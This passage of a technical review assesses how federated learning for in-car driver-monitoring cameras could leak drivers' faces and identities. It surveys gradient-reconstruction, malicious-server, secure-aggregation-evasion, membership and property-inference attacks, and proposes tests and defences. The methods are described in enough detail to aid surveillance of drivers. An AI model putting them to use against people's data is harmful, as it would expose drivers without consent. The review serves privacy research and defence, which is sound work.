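The most consistent finding is that local training makes reconstruction harder. Du and colleagues had a participant train on the same eight small pictures for one to eight steps. They treated reconstructions with an LPIPS score above 0.1 as unrecognisable, and the score rose from 0.005 after one step to 0.117 after four and 0.227 after eight. Guo and colleagues gave the server the participant's learning rate, batch size and number of passes so that it could imitate the local training, but its reconstructions of small pictures still scored only 11.5 to 15.2 decibels. They scored 10.5 to 11.6 when the server treated the update as a single gradient.

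Du and colleagues found that reconstruction attacks worked well on batches of fewer than about 30 images smaller than 64 by 64 pixels, but worked poorly beyond those limits. FedLeak has since exceeded that batch size, working on 64 photographs at once.

The teams disagree more about how the training stage affects reconstruction. Du and colleagues attacked nine networks through 100 rounds and found that reconstruction worked only early on. On VGG-11, the reconstruction score stayed below 10 decibels after about 15 rounds. Fan and colleagues attacked at intervals up to round 10,000 and saw little change in reconstruction after the first few rounds, though a network with random parameters leaked somewhat more than a pretrained one (19.6 decibels compared with 17.7).

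The results for network size conflict. Guo and colleagues found that a single image was harder to recover from ResNet-50 than a batch of 64 from the smaller ResNet-18. Fan and colleagues, however, found that increasing the network from 10 layers to 34 improved their reconstructions by 1.2 to 1.9 decibels. One possible explanation is that a larger network's gradient contains more information but is harder to search, so only a strong attack benefits.

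Du and colleagues also found that *skip connections*, which carry values past one or more layers, made networks leak more, especially near the input. In GoogLeNet, they reconstructed a better image by matching the gradient of one block, which held about 2% of the parameters, than by matching the whole gradient. An attacker can therefore pick out the most revealing part of an update, so a carmaker that sends fewer numbers will not necessarily reduce leakage in proportion.

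### Reconstructing video

The results above concern individual images, but a cabin camera records video. Rasul, Alqobaisi and colleagues (2025) describe *Images in Motion?* as the first study of this kind of leakage from video. They shrank each frame of three surveillance recordings from 240 by 320 pixels to 32 by 32, keeping about one pixel in 75. They trained a small, old-fashioned network on one frame at a time, and an attacker used the gradients to recover the frames.

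The attack recovered the sequence of small frames. The researchers then used sharpening software to enlarge them to 128 by 128 pixels, sometimes with real frames from the same recording as a guide. Sharpening made the frames look better, but it recovered little of the detail lost in shrinking them and made little difference to how closely they matched the originals. For one recording, the SSIM score was 0.203 before sharpening, 0.215 after it, and 0.226 with several real frames as a guide.

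The second experiment is closer to modern practice. A *pretrained feature extractor*, a network that has finished learning, turned each video clip into lists of numbers, and the researchers trained only a small classifier on those lists. They attacked the classifier's gradients for 20,000 iterations but did not recover the lists, so they had nothing from which to rebuild the video.

This protection has limits. In a follow-up with small pictures, two attacks recovered the extractor's output when the classifier was very simple, but failed when it was moderately complex. That same classifier leaked the pictures when trained on them directly. The researchers do not yet know why the extractor helps so much. They also used one of the earliest attacks, so FedLeak or a generator-based attack might do better.

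### What this means for a fleet of cars

None of these attack studies used cabin images. A driver-monitoring fleet would have some conditions that protect drivers and others that are unusually good for an attacker.

**Many local training steps protect drivers most.** A car that holds 1,000 images and uses batches of 32 would take about 160 steps in five passes. FedLeak's reconstruction quality had already fallen to 13.6 decibels after 12 steps. Because the carmaker writes the training program, its server would know every setting and could imitate the local training. The tests suggest that this improves reconstruction only modestly.

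However, carmakers have a reason to use fewer local steps, because more steps increase client drift, which lowers accuracy. Sending a single gradient per round avoids the drift, but a single gradient is the easiest update to attack. Fan and colleagues saw the same trade-off in tissue images, where accuracy was about 90% with one local step and 85% with 12.

**Batches of about 32 frames protect privacy less than they seem to.** Unlike 32 unrelated photographs, frames from one car are nearly identical, so their average gradient resembles that of one typical frame. Guo and colleagues did find repeated labels a serious obstacle to reconstruction. With four pictures in a batch, the score fell from 22.0 decibels when all the labels differed to 14.0 when they were all the same, because the attacker could no longer separate the pictures. But an attacker does not need to separate 32 views of one face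 to identify the driver. The diffusion-model attack by Li and colleagues used this shortcut.

The same face also appears in a car's training data round after round. An operator who keeps every update from that car could look for a face that fits all of them, which would partly make up for a poor reconstruction from any single round. Valadi and colleagues list correlations between rounds among the leaks that still need study.

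**Small networks could be easier or harder to attack.** FedLeak reconstructed images slightly less well from MobileNetV2, a compact network designed for phones, than from ResNet10 (16.9 versus 17.7 decibels). Small networks have fewer parameters, which gives the attacker less information, but they often use small inputs, which are easier to reconstruct. The eyes-only drowsiness detector by Guettas and colleagues could therefore be among the easier targets.

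**Freezing a network's lower layers usually helps protect the driver's privacy.** Carmakers may freeze these layers to save bandwidth, as Yuan and colleagues did in FedPC. The car then sends no gradients for them, and gradients from the layers closest to the image tend to reveal the most about it. The results with feature extractors also suggest that freezing helps. However, Guo and colleagues recovered low-resolution pictures, including celebrity faces, when participants froze the original network and trained only small added parts. Their attack failed on large photographs.

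The exception is normalisation. A carmaker that freezes the lower layers may also fix their stored averages, which puts those layers in inference mode. The same change made ResNet18 and YOLOv8-nano vulnerable. RetinaNet resisted reconstruction despite this change, so a carmaker would have to test its own network.

The fixed camera helps the attacker. Du and colleagues found that generator-based attacks did badly when the generator's training images differed from the target's, and Guo and colleagues thought an attacker would rarely have closely matching images. A carmaker would have them, because its test footage comes from the same camera position. It could also train a network to turn gradients directly into cabin images, a method that Guo and colleagues found worked equally well early and late in training.

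A good generator can also give misleading results. When Guo and colleagues replaced the real gradient with random noise and gave the generator only the label, it still produced a plausible picture of the right kind of object.

**Reconstruction attacks may lose privacy-sensitive details first.** In tests by Du and colleagues, the attacks recovered the outline of a clock but not the time it showed, and the background of a sign but not its text. The attacker already knows that a person was sitting behind the wheel, so the harm to the driver would come from revealing a recognisable face or the state of the eyelids, which depend on small details. The label in the update may still reveal that the driver's eyes were closed.

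**Compression may help, but the evidence conflicts.** Carmakers might round the numbers in an update to save bandwidth. Du and colleagues found that storing each number in two bits stopped the attacks in one of their tests and lowered accuracy by no more than 5%. Rounding also stopped FedLeak in Fan and colleagues' tests, but the model's accuracy fell to about 10%. Fan and colleagues tested a stronger attack on harder images, so their result is the safer basis for planning.

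A fleet that trains on full-face frames for several passes per round looks like a poor target for an honest-but-curious server. The server might sometimes recover a rough face, but would have trouble knowing whether it was the right one. A fleet that sends a single gradient from small images, with fixed normalisation, looks much more exposed. Both could be described as federated learning, and a customer could not tell which one a car used.

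### The test that would settle it

In these experiments, the closest data to cabin footage are celebrity portraits and surveillance video. Neither has cabin footage's unusual combination of features: one person fills much of the frame, the camera angle is known, the light is infrared, and hundreds of frames are nearly identical.

A useful experiment would record perhaps 200 consenting volunteers with a production camera in one car model. The researchers would give the attacker footage of 100 volunteers, as a stand-in for the carmaker's existing test footage. The other 100 would represent customers, each with a simulated car that trains only on that person's frames.

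The simulated cars would train as a real fleet might, using batches of 32 and a compact network pretrained on the first group's footage. The researchers would vary the number of local steps from one to about 160, and test each setting with and without frozen layers and fixed normalisation. They would attack updates from early and late rounds, both one at a time and with several from the same car combined. The attacks should include FedLeak and a generator trained on the first group's footage, because the failure of a weak attack would be little evidence of privacy.

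Face-recognition software would then try to match each reconstruction to one of the 100 customers, using separate photographs of them. Guessing would be right 1% of the time, so if the researchers attacked 20 updates from each customer, they would expect about 20 correct matches by luck among the 2,000 reconstructions. Getting 200 correct matches would show that the updates identify people, even if the pictures looked blurred. The researchers should also repeat the matching with lists of two people, to cover an operator who already knows which household an update came from.

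The researchers should also run the same attack on an update from a different car, to measure how often the generator alone produces a match. They should report results for the worst-protected drivers separately, because an average could hide a few people whose faces can be reconstructed clearly in almost every round.

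## What if the server operator changes the model so that it leaks more?

Reconstruction is hard under realistic conditions mainly because an update averages over many images, and the attacker has to search for images that would produce that average. An honest-but-curious server has to work with this average, but a malicious server can avoid the problem by changing the model it sends out at the start of every round. The gradient depends on the model as much as on the images, and with the right parameters the images barely mix in the update.

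### How one image stands out from a batch

Dividing a fully connected layer's weight gradient by its bias gradient recovers the input exactly when there is one image, but gives only a blend when there are several. Many networks follow such a layer with ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so an image with a negative value at an output adds nothing to that output's gradient. If a car averages over 32 images and 31 of them give a negative value at one output, that output's gradient comes entirely from the remaining image. Averaging divides both the weight gradient and the bias gradient by 32, which cancels out when the server divides one by the other, so the server recovers that image exactly.

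A model sometimes leaks images even when the server hasn't changed it. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021) measured this in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, using a first layer with 1,000 outputs and batches of 100 ImageNet photographs. With ordinary random weights, 21.8% of the photographs could be recovered exactly. When the server chose weights that gave most images negative values, the share rose to 45.7%, and their best result was above half. Training didn't stop the accidental leak. On small pictures, the share was 23% before training and 27% after 30 passes over the data.

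Boenisch and colleagues extended the attack to networks that start with convolutional layers by altering those layers to pass the image unchanged to the first fully connected layer. This attack should be harder in the many compact networks that average each filter's output over the whole frame before that layer, since the averaging destroys the image.

In *Robbing the Fed*, Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2021) had the server add a layer to the model. The layer sorts images into bands by a simple quantity, such as brightness, and the server can reconstruct almost perfectly any image that is alone in its band. The researchers recovered most of a batch of 64 photographs, with an average score of 75.75 decibels, far higher than gradient matching has achieved on batches. A smaller version, which adds about 1% to the network's parameters, targets a single image per batch. From a batch of 16,384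 photographs, it recovered one of a minibus with a readable licence plate, which they blanked out before publishing. They calculated that a server could expect to recover one image from every four batches, whatever their size.

In *Fishing for User Data in Large-Batch Federated Learning via Gradient Magnification*, Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022) changed only the model's parameters, not its architecture, so that one image contributes far more to the gradient than the rest. The server then runs ordinary gradient matching on what is nearly a single image's gradient, so the attack works on batches of any size. Guo and colleagues found that batch size made no difference to the quality of the reconstructed images. They also found that the attack worked better on trained networks than on untrained ones, the reverse of their result for honest-but-curious attacks. The server can choose which label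 to magnify, such as "eyes closed" in a driver-monitoring system.

Large batches and local training help make a fleet a poor target for an honest server. Here, therefore, large batches hardly matter, and local training still helps, but less. When Fowl and colleagues split 64 photographs over eight local steps, about 70% of the images were still identifiable. A car might take 160 steps, which they did not test. Images of the same person in the same seat have similar brightness, so they would often share a band and be blended together. This might protect drivers a little, but the blend would still show the driver.

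### Is it easy to notice?

Researchers disagree about which of these changes are easy to detect, and each team tends to find the others' attacks easy to spot. Boenisch and colleagues described their own changes as inconspicuous, but pointed out that the layer Fowl and colleagues add has many identical rows of weights and that the method from Wen and colleagues sets many parameters to zero. Fowl and colleagues had already noted that a server could disguise the rows by shuffling them and mixing in ordinary ones. They also noted that the layer could train normally for months until the server sent parameters that switched the leak on. Inspecting the architecture once, before training starts, would miss this change.

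Guo and colleagues found the attack from Fowl and colleagues very effective, recovering 60 or 61 of 64 images. They still concluded that malicious-server attacks are impractical because participants can detect them easily, but they based this on other people's work and did not test detection themselves. Participants also have to check the model to detect an attack, and a car that installs and trains whatever model it receives will miss even a crude one.

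### A design that leaks in plain sight

The server operator may not need to hide anything. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026) studied low-rank fine-tuning, an efficient way to adapt a large pretrained network. The car keeps the network's own parameters fixed and trains small added matrices. For the vision transformer in the study, this cuts the update from roughly 21 million numbers to about 3.5 million, which reduces leakage to some extent.

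A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes them together, using *position parameters* to keep track of where each patch belongs. Low-rank fine-tuning normally leaves these parameters fixed, so the update reveals little about position, and reconstructed images often have jumbled patches. Badiya and colleagues had the server require participants to train extra position parameters in every block of the network. The gradients of those parameters helped to put the patches back in order.

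On faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, this raised the reconstruction score from 11.71 to 19.54 decibels. The typical pixel error fell from about a quarter of the range between black and white to about a tenth. The conditions favored the attacker: one image per update, one training step, and a face generator trained on CelebA-HQ, a cleaned-up selection from the same collection. In a separate test on smaller faces, the gain was about 10 decibels for single images, 6 for batches of four, 2 for batches of 16 and just over 1 for batches of 32. At 32, the score was only 11.89 even with the extra parameters. A car that averages over 32 frames would therefore be much safer than in the single-image results, though less so if the frames are nearly identical.

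Badiya and colleagues argue that this server is still honest-but-curious because it tells the participants what architecture they are training, leaves the training procedure alone and plants no hidden parameters. The change also didn't reduce the model's accuracy, which went from 97.7% to 97.8% on small pictures and from 84.4% to 85.0% on photographs of cars. They consider a server malicious when it hands out a poor model in order to steal data.

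Guo and colleagues define the term differently, and call a server malicious if it modifies the architecture to worsen leakage. That would cover this server, since Badiya and colleagues introduced the parameters to see whether they would leak. The accuracy gains are too small to be a convincing motive, and the gain on small pictures is no larger than the variation between runs. So "honest" seems the wrong word for a server that picks the design to increase leakage. But a carmaker with no interest in drivers' faces could pick the same design to gain 0.6 percentage points of accuracy, and its drivers would be just as exposed. Drivers can't observe the motive, but outsiders can measure how much a design leaks, so leakage is the better thing to regulate.

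### An attack that checks its own results

In most reconstruction attacks, the attacker can't tell a true picture from an invented one. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an attack that lets the server operator do so for one kind of network. Each output of the first layer divides the possible inputs into those that activate it and those that don't. By comparing outputs whose dividing lines run parallel, the operator learns what lies in the slice between them. The operator then divides the slice more finely in the next round, and an algebraic test on the two rounds' results shows whether each finer slice holds exactly one record. If so, the operator can compute each record exactly and know that it is correct.

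The main tests used tables of numbers, where nobody can judge by eye whether a reconstruction looks plausible. The server recovered all 2,048 of one participant's census records in 11 rounds and confirmed in the twelfth that they were correct. The best earlier method needed 20 rounds, even when given a setting that a real attacker would have to guess. After four rounds, that method had recovered nearly 1,000 correct records mixed with about 430 false ones, with no way to tell them apart. The new attack also recovered complete sets of small colour pictures.

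The attack assumes a malicious server that can change the model's parameters but not its architecture, and participants who apply whatever they receive without checking it. The server needs to know only the range of possible input values, which is public for pixels, and doesn't need a sample of similar data. The attack also assumes that participants compute one gradient over all their data in each round. When they trained locally instead, the server recovered about 25% to 84% of 1,024 records, including some false positives.

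The main limit of this attack for cabin cameras is that Diana and colleagues attacked only fully connected networks and left other kinds to future work. A car would also have to take part in a dozen rounds with the same images, although a malicious server could keep choosing the same car. If somebody extended the attack to networks that process camera images, it would harm drivers more than a sharper picture would, because an insurer or an investigator could then rely on the result.

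### Sending different cars different models

Secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum of many cars' updates. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) showed in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* that a malicious server can get around this protection without breaking the cryptography.

Suppose three cars would normally compute gradients of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4 for some parameter. The server sees only the sum, 0.5, and can't tell what each car contributed. Now suppose it sends the third car the normal model and sends the other two a model altered so that every gradient is zero whatever the images show. The sum is 0 + 0 + 0.4, which is the third car's update. The same method works with a thousand cars, takes one round and requires no knowledge of the drivers. The server can then run any reconstruction attack on the isolated update.

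In a subtler version, the server blocks the other cars' contributions to only a couple of parameters and trains the target's model so that those parameters react to one particular image. In tests on small pictures, using two parameters of a 20-layer network, the server could tell with about 99% accuracy whether the image was in the target's batch, for batches of up to 128 images.

Pasquini and colleagues proposed several defenses. The simplest is for a car to drop out when its entire gradient is zero, which almost never happens in honest training. If all these cars drop out, too few remain for the secure aggregation to finish, and the server gets nothing. The two-parameter version of the attack passes this check because a few zeros in a gradient are normal.

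A sounder defence is for the cars to check that they all received the same model. Each car computes a *hash* of its model, a short fingerprint that changes if any parameter changes, and sends it to the others. Cars in these schemes can communicate only through the server, which could replace the hashes, so each car has to sign its hash with a digital key that the others trust. This adds a round of communication, which Pasquini and colleagues found a way to avoid. In secure aggregation, cars hide their updates behind random masks that cancel out in the sum. If each mask also depends on the model, the masks cancel only when every car has the same model.

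A carmaker could record the hash of every round's model in a public log and have each car check its model against the log before training. Google keeps a similar log for the programs that process its keyboard data.

| Check | Different models for different cars | One altered model for every car |
|---|---|---|
| Car drops out if its gradient is all zeros | Stops the simple version only | No effect |
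| Cars compare signed hashes | Stops it | No effect |
| Masks depend on the model | Stops it | No effect |
| Car checks a public log of hashes | Stops it | Leaves evidence, if someone inspects the models |
| Car tests the model before training | Might notice | Might notice |

The last check would look for signs of altered weights. In the experiment by Boenisch and colleagues, altered weights raised the share of active outputs that responded to only one image from 4.4% to 51.4%. A car could measure this share on its own stored frames. That would catch the known attack, but an attacker who knew about the check would try to stay below its limit. No check in the table would flag the extra position parameters in the work by Badiya and colleagues, because every car would receive the same openly declared design.

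Secure aggregation still gives some protection when every car gets the same altered model. Fowl and colleagues point out that images may leak from the sum, but the server doesn't learn whose they are. That protects the owner of a minibus photograph, but a cabin image can still identify the driver because it shows their face.

Consistency checks also work poorly with some training schemes. Cars park and connect at different times, so a carmaker may prefer an *asynchronous* scheme, in which each car trains on the version of the model it last received. Cars then train on different models by design, and Pasquini and colleagues regard the problem as open in that case.

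### Who controls the car's software?

All of these checks run in the car, in software the carmaker writes. A remote update could remove the checks or make the car upload its images, so a carmaker that wanted to see a particular driver would not need a specially designed model. The carmaker probably issues the cars' digital keys too, so it could register fake cars that all contribute zeros and isolate a real car's update while every hash matched.

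Protection against a dishonest carmaker therefore has to come from outside the mathematics. A software signature proves who issued the software and that nobody has changed it since, but a dishonest carmaker can sign its own spyware. An independent reviewer has to read the code, publish the hash of the version they read, and be able to confirm that cars on the road run that version. The law also has to impose heavy penalties for cheating.

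A dishonest carmaker would be harder to catch altering the model than uploading the camera data directly. The code in the car stays exactly as the auditor approved it, and the update has its usual size and destination, so an audit of the software alone would pass. Auditors would therefore need access to the models as well. Since there may be hundreds of rounds, the practical arrangement is probably for the carmaker to log every model's hash, keep the models, and let the auditor pick some at random to check afterwards.

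The threat is most serious when the carmaker is honest but someone else controls the server, whether a supplier, a hacker or, as Boenisch and colleagues suggest, a rogue employee. This attacker can choose which model the cars receive, but can't make them upload images without the key that signs the cars' software. Altering the model is therefore the attacker's best way to get the images. Fowl and colleagues describe an outside company in the same position when it trains its model through someone else's federated learning system.

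Here the checks are worth having, because the company that writes them wants them to work. The car's software can fix the architecture and reject any model with an extra layer. It can also keep its own lower layers and accept only the upper ones from the server, which should stop the server from altering the lower layers to pass the image through. The carmaker can recompute each round's average on a separate computer and sign the result, so that a hacker would have to break into both. With these measures, a supplier's server could learn only roughly as much as an honest-but-curious one. Without them, even a fleet that averages over large batches and trains for many local steps may be exposed to whoever controls the server.

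## Can an attacker tell whose images were used, or learn something about a driver?

An attacker who can't reconstruct a driver's picture can still test a guess. Someone who suspects that Anna has been driving her brother's car needs only a yes or no, which is far less information than the 50,176 pixels of a greyscale frame. The attacker might also want to know whether the driver wears glasses, whether a second person has started using the car, or whether anyone has been texting at the wheel.

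### How membership inference works

Training usually lowers a model's error more on the training images than on other images, so a low error on an image is some evidence that it was in the training data. In the simplest membership attack, which Yeom and colleagues described in 2018, the attacker runs the model on an image and guesses that it was used in training if the error is below a fixed limit.

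A single error limit for deciding whether an image was used in training doesn't suit every image, because some are easier than others. Any decent model has a low error on a sharp frame of a driver looking straight ahead, even if it never trained on that frame. A frame of someone squinting behind reflective glasses may have a high error even after training.

In 2017 Reza Shokri and colleagues introduced *shadow models*, imitations of the target model that the attacker trains on similar data. The attacker knows which images went into each imitation, so they can study how a model behaves on images it has trained on. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) used shadow models to judge each image separately. Its *likelihood-ratio attack* has four steps.

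1. The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them on data that includes the candidate image and half on data that does not.
2. For each shadow model, the attacker notes the probability p that it gives to the image's correct label, and converts it to log(p/(1 − p)). On this scale the values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the models that trained on the image and another to the models that did not.
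4. The attacker runs the target model on the image and compares the heights of the two curves at the resulting value. If the "trained" curve is much higher there, the image was probably in the training data.

Suppose the shadow models that trained on the squinting driver's frame average 4 on this scale, the others average 2, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. If the target model gives the correct label a probability of 98.9%, its value is 4.5, where the "trained" curve is about 20 times as high as the other. For the easy frame, the two averages might be 4.6 and 4.5. The same 98.9% then gives a ratio of almost 1, which is almost no evidence either way.

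The attack takes a modest amount of computation. Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models in their tests on small images. Each took about six minutes to train, so training them all one after another would take about 26 hours. A version that needs less computation trains only models that have never seen the candidate image, which the attacker can do in advance. It identified at most 20% fewer training images. A carmaker could train good shadow models on its footage of test drivers, while an outsider would probably have to get the same car and film people in it.

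*A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) still treats the method as the state of the art when the attacker can train enough shadow models. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) describes a newer test that raised the share of members found by more than 25% over strong earlier attacks when false accusations are rare.

### Why false accusations matter most

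Early studies reported an attack's average accuracy on an even mix of members and non-members, where random guessing would be right half the time. Carlini and colleagues argued that this average is a poor measure of the threat to privacy. An attack that identifies one person in a thousand with certainty and guesses at random about the rest has the same average accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time about everybody, but only the first threatens anyone's privacy.

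On a model that recognises ten kinds of object, the fixed-limit attack could show that an image had not been in the training data, but not that one had. It was right about 60% of the time overall. It was always right about the 1% of images it ranked least likely to have been in the training data, but right only 48% of the time about the 1% it ranked most likely.

Researchers therefore now tend to fix the *false-positive rate*, the share of non-members that the attack wrongly labels as members, at a very low value such as 0.1%, and report the *true-positive rate*, the share of members that it finds. The table shows how Carlini and colleagues ranked four attacks on two sets of small pictures, CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object, and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred.

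| Attack | Average accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Members found at 0.1% false positives, CIFAR-10 | Members found at 0.1% false positives, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit on the error (Yeom and colleagues) | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models (Shokri and colleagues) | 59.6% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Attack on outliers only (Long and colleagues) | 53.5% | 2.2% | 4.7% |
| Likelihood ratio (Carlini and colleagues) | 63.8% | 8.4% | 27.6% |

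The attack on outliers has the lowest average accuracy in the table, but it is better than two of the other attacks at identifying members without falsely flagging non-members.

An attack with a low false-positive rate can still make mostly false accusations if few of the candidates are members. For example, if an attack that finds 5% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate is run on 10,000 candidates, and fewer than about 200 of them are members, it will on average flag more non-members than members.

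- If 100 of them are members, the attack correctly accuses about 5 people and wrongly accuses about 10 of the 9,900 others. Two accusations in three are wrong.
- If 5,000 of them are members, it correctly accuses about 250 and wrongly accuses about 5. About 98% of the accusations are right.

An insurer who used the attack to test everyone in a city would mostly accuse people whose images were never used in training. A server operator trying to learn which of two people in a household drives the car could trust a positive result much more, because one of them almost certainly does. In both cases, the attack would identify only one in twenty of the people whose images were used.

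### Watching the updates over many rounds

A server operator sees each car's separate updates over time as well as the finished model. *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018) tested how much such updates help an attacker guess whether an image was in the training data. Four participants trained a model on CIFAR-100. An honest-but-curious server that kept five of each participant's updates guessed correctly 85.1% of the time with AlexNet and 79.2% with DenseNet, a better network. A participant who saw only the combined model was right 73.1% and 72.2% of the time, respectively.

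Later updates leaked more. The server was right 57.4% of the time when it used updates from rounds 5 to 25, and 85.1% of the time when it used rounds 100 to 300. Nasr and colleagues think this is because a model learns general features early and details specific to individual images late. In tests by Du and colleagues, reconstruction worked only in the early rounds, so an operator who keeps every update can use the early ones for reconstruction and the late ones for this attack.

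These are average accuracies, and the likelihood-ratio work shows that averages are a poor guide. The attacker also had a large advantage, because it trained its attack on 15,000 images that it knew the participants had used. A carmaker would not normally have any of its customers' images, let alone half of them.

*FedMIA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024) needs no shadow models because it compares cars with one another. The server computes the gradient that the candidate image would produce and measures how closely each car's update points in the same direction. The other cars presumably don't have the image, so their scores show what is normal in that round. If the others average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.02 and the target car scores 0.08, the target is three standard deviations above their average, which would happen by chance about once in 740 times. The server repeats this in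 every round and averages the results. Zhu and colleagues point out that membership attacks, unlike reconstruction, do not depend on small batches or few local steps.

Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *United We Defend*, measured how well seven such attacks work, including two versions of FedMIA. Ten participants trained on CIFAR-100 for up to 100 rounds, going through their data once per round. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attacks found between 2% and 12% of members. Their AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.89. AUC is the chance that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

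The attacks became far stronger when the participants' data differed. One version of FedMIA identified about 13% of the training images when images were spread evenly across participants, and 76% when some participants had many images of certain objects and few of others. This is a concern for driver monitoring because each car records only its own one or two drivers, and some cars will have many "drowsy" frames while most have almost none.

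Other features of the experiment exaggerate the risk. The model was right only 46% of the time on new images, so it could fit its training images much better than new ones. On CIFAR-10, which has as many labels as a typical distraction dataset, a FedMIA attack identified only about 1% of the training images. The attackers also watched the same ten participants throughout, whereas a car in a large fleet would join few rounds. I expect the figures for a large, well-trained fleet to be much lower than 12%, but good accuracy alone does not guarantee that. Carlini and colleagues found CIFAR-10 models easier to attack at very low false-positive rates than ImageNet models, although the CIFAR-10 models did much better on new images.

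Bai and colleagues also found that using each image less often reduces the leak. They had half of the participants train on only some of the labels in each round, and on fewer labels as training went on. The AUC of the FedMIA attack on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.82 to 0.51, while the model lost 4 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 7 on CIFAR-10. A drowsiness detector with two labels could hardly use this method, but its cars could still limit how many rounds they use each image in.

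An attacker can also alter the model. In another test by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker raised the model's error on the candidate image. If a participant held that image, its local training brought the error sharply back down; otherwise the error stayed high. When the server did this and also cut the target off from everyone else's updates, the attack's accuracy with AlexNet rose from 85.1% to 92.1%. Cars that compare model hashes would notice that the target had received a different model, but not that a participant had poisoned the model they all share. Such poisoning raised a participant's attack accuracy from 73.1% to 76.3%. *Find a Scapegoat* (2025) describes a version in which the participant designs its harmful updates to look like ordinary ones.

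### Is the secret an image or a person?

All of these attacks start with a candidate image. An attacker who already holds a frame from a cabin camera can see who is in it, and learns very little more by finding out that the car trained on it. Knowing that a particular image was used would be more useful to the driver. Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) note in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* that it can expose a company that trained on data it had no right to use.

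*Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022) defines subject membership as whether a given person's data, rather than a particular image, was in any participant's dataset, however that data was divided among them. The attacker needs data from the same person, but not the data the model trained on. For a driver such as Anna, that means other pictures of her, preferably taken with a similar infrared camera.

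What an attacker learns from finding out that someone's images were used depends on what the attacker already knows. The server operator knows which cars take part, and the carmaker usually knows who owns them, so finding the owner's face in the training data would not surprise them. The sensitive information is who else drove. In a family car, it could be a teenager whom the insurance does not cover, and in a company car, an employee who was off sick that day. An abusive partner might want to know whether a new person is driving. An outsider who has only the finished model would usually learn only that the person drove one of the participating cars.

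The drowsiness detector by Guettas and colleagues incidentally gives a hint of how strongly a model's accuracy might reveal whose images it was trained on. If an attacker ran 100 labelled clips of one person through it, it would get about 95 right for someone in the training data and about 78 right for the average outsider. But if everyone had a similar number of clips, two of the eight outsiders account for most of that gap, and the other six would have looked much like training drivers.

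The fixed-limit attack has the same weakness. Poor accuracy shows that the model has probably never trained on this person, but good accuracy may only mean that the person's eyes are easy for the model. Shadow models would help here too, by showing how well a model that never trained on Anna usually does on her. A fleet with many thousands of drivers should also narrow the accuracy gap between people the model trained on and people it didn't, which carmakers want anyway for safety.

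None of the studies described here tested membership inference on drivers. The membership experiments used photographs of objects, shopping records, hospital records, reviews and location check-ins. *SecureDrive-FL* trained on driver images and lists membership inference as a threat, but tested only tampering by participants and by an attacker on the network. A useful test would need cars with one or two drivers each, thousands of near-identical frames per person, and a list of people who were and were not in the training data. It should count an attack as successful only if the attack identifies the right person at a very low false-positive rate.

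### Noticing a new driver

Property inference is closer to what someone might ask about a shared car. Melis and colleagues tested it on faces, so their experiment is the most relevant to cabin cameras.

The attacker is one of the participants and receives the shared model in every round. It subtracts its own contribution from the change in the model to get the combined update of everyone else. To find out whether a particular person appears in the other participants' photos, the attacker computes gradients on its own photos of that person and on photos of other people. It trains a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart and runs it on the real updates. Training the classifier took under a minute on average and did not need a graphics processor.

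The shared model was trained to tell men from women, which doesn't require recognising individuals. With one other participant and batches of 32 small face photos, the attack still detected three of the five people tested with an AUC above 0.8 when half of a batch's photos showed that person. When the model was trained on another set of photos to classify gender, smiles, race or hair colour, the attack detected sunglasses almost perfectly and ordinary glasses with an AUC between 0.94 and 0.97.

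This works because the network separates images by many traits besides the one it is trained to predict, and the gradients contain information about those traits. When Melis and colleagues plotted the features from each layer of the gender model, the upper layer grouped the photos by gender, but the lower layers grouped them by race.

The timing experiments matter most for drivers. In one, the researchers put photos of two people into the other participant's training data in alternating blocks of 500 iterations. The attacker's classifier for each person gave high scores during that person's blocks, while a classifier for a third person, absent from the data, gave low scores throughout. In another, two participants trained together for 250 rounds before a newcomer joined with photos of one person. The attacker's score for that person immediately jumped from about 0 to almost 1. That test used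 federated averaging over each participant's whole dataset, so local training did not hide the person's presence in the data.

The server operator could also be the attacker. If a car belongs to a man who lives alone, and from March its updates start to match gradients from somebody else's face, the operator learns that another person has begun driving it and roughly when. The change may mean that he has started a relationship, has a new carer or has lent the car out. An operator with photos of likely candidates could identify the new driver.

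The operator might not need photos of the particular people involved. Melis and colleagues trained a similar classifier to detect whether the people in a picture were of the same gender, using a model meant to spot young adults. They needed only labelled pictures of the same general kind. A carmaker could likewise use its test footage to train a classifier to detect when a car's images show two different drivers. Nobody has tried this on cars, but the test footage would be ideal because it has the same camera, seat and lighting.

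The attack has clear limits.

- **Some faces escaped it.** When several participants trained with federated averaging, the attack detected two of the people tested and failed on two others. Melis and colleagues could not always predict which traits a model would separate.
- **It needs plenty of images of the person.** In the federated averaging tests, 80% of the target's photos showed the person in question. A friend who borrows the car for one weekend might supply 50 of its 1,000 images, and the experiments say little about so small a share.
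- **It fades in a crowd.** With about a dozen participants the AUC was still around 0.8 for two traits, and then it fell. With thousands of cars, a participant would probably learn nothing.

The last limit doesn't help against the server operator, who sees each car's update before combining it with the rest. Hiding the individual updates would therefore help a lot. Adding noise that protects only single images would not help much, because a driver's face is in nearly all of the car's images.

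Sending less of the update doesn't help much either. In a test on written reviews, the attack identified the region an author came from with an AUC of 0.93 when participants sent their whole update, and 0.84 when they sent a tenth of it. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, made the attack stronger.

### What the finished model reveals

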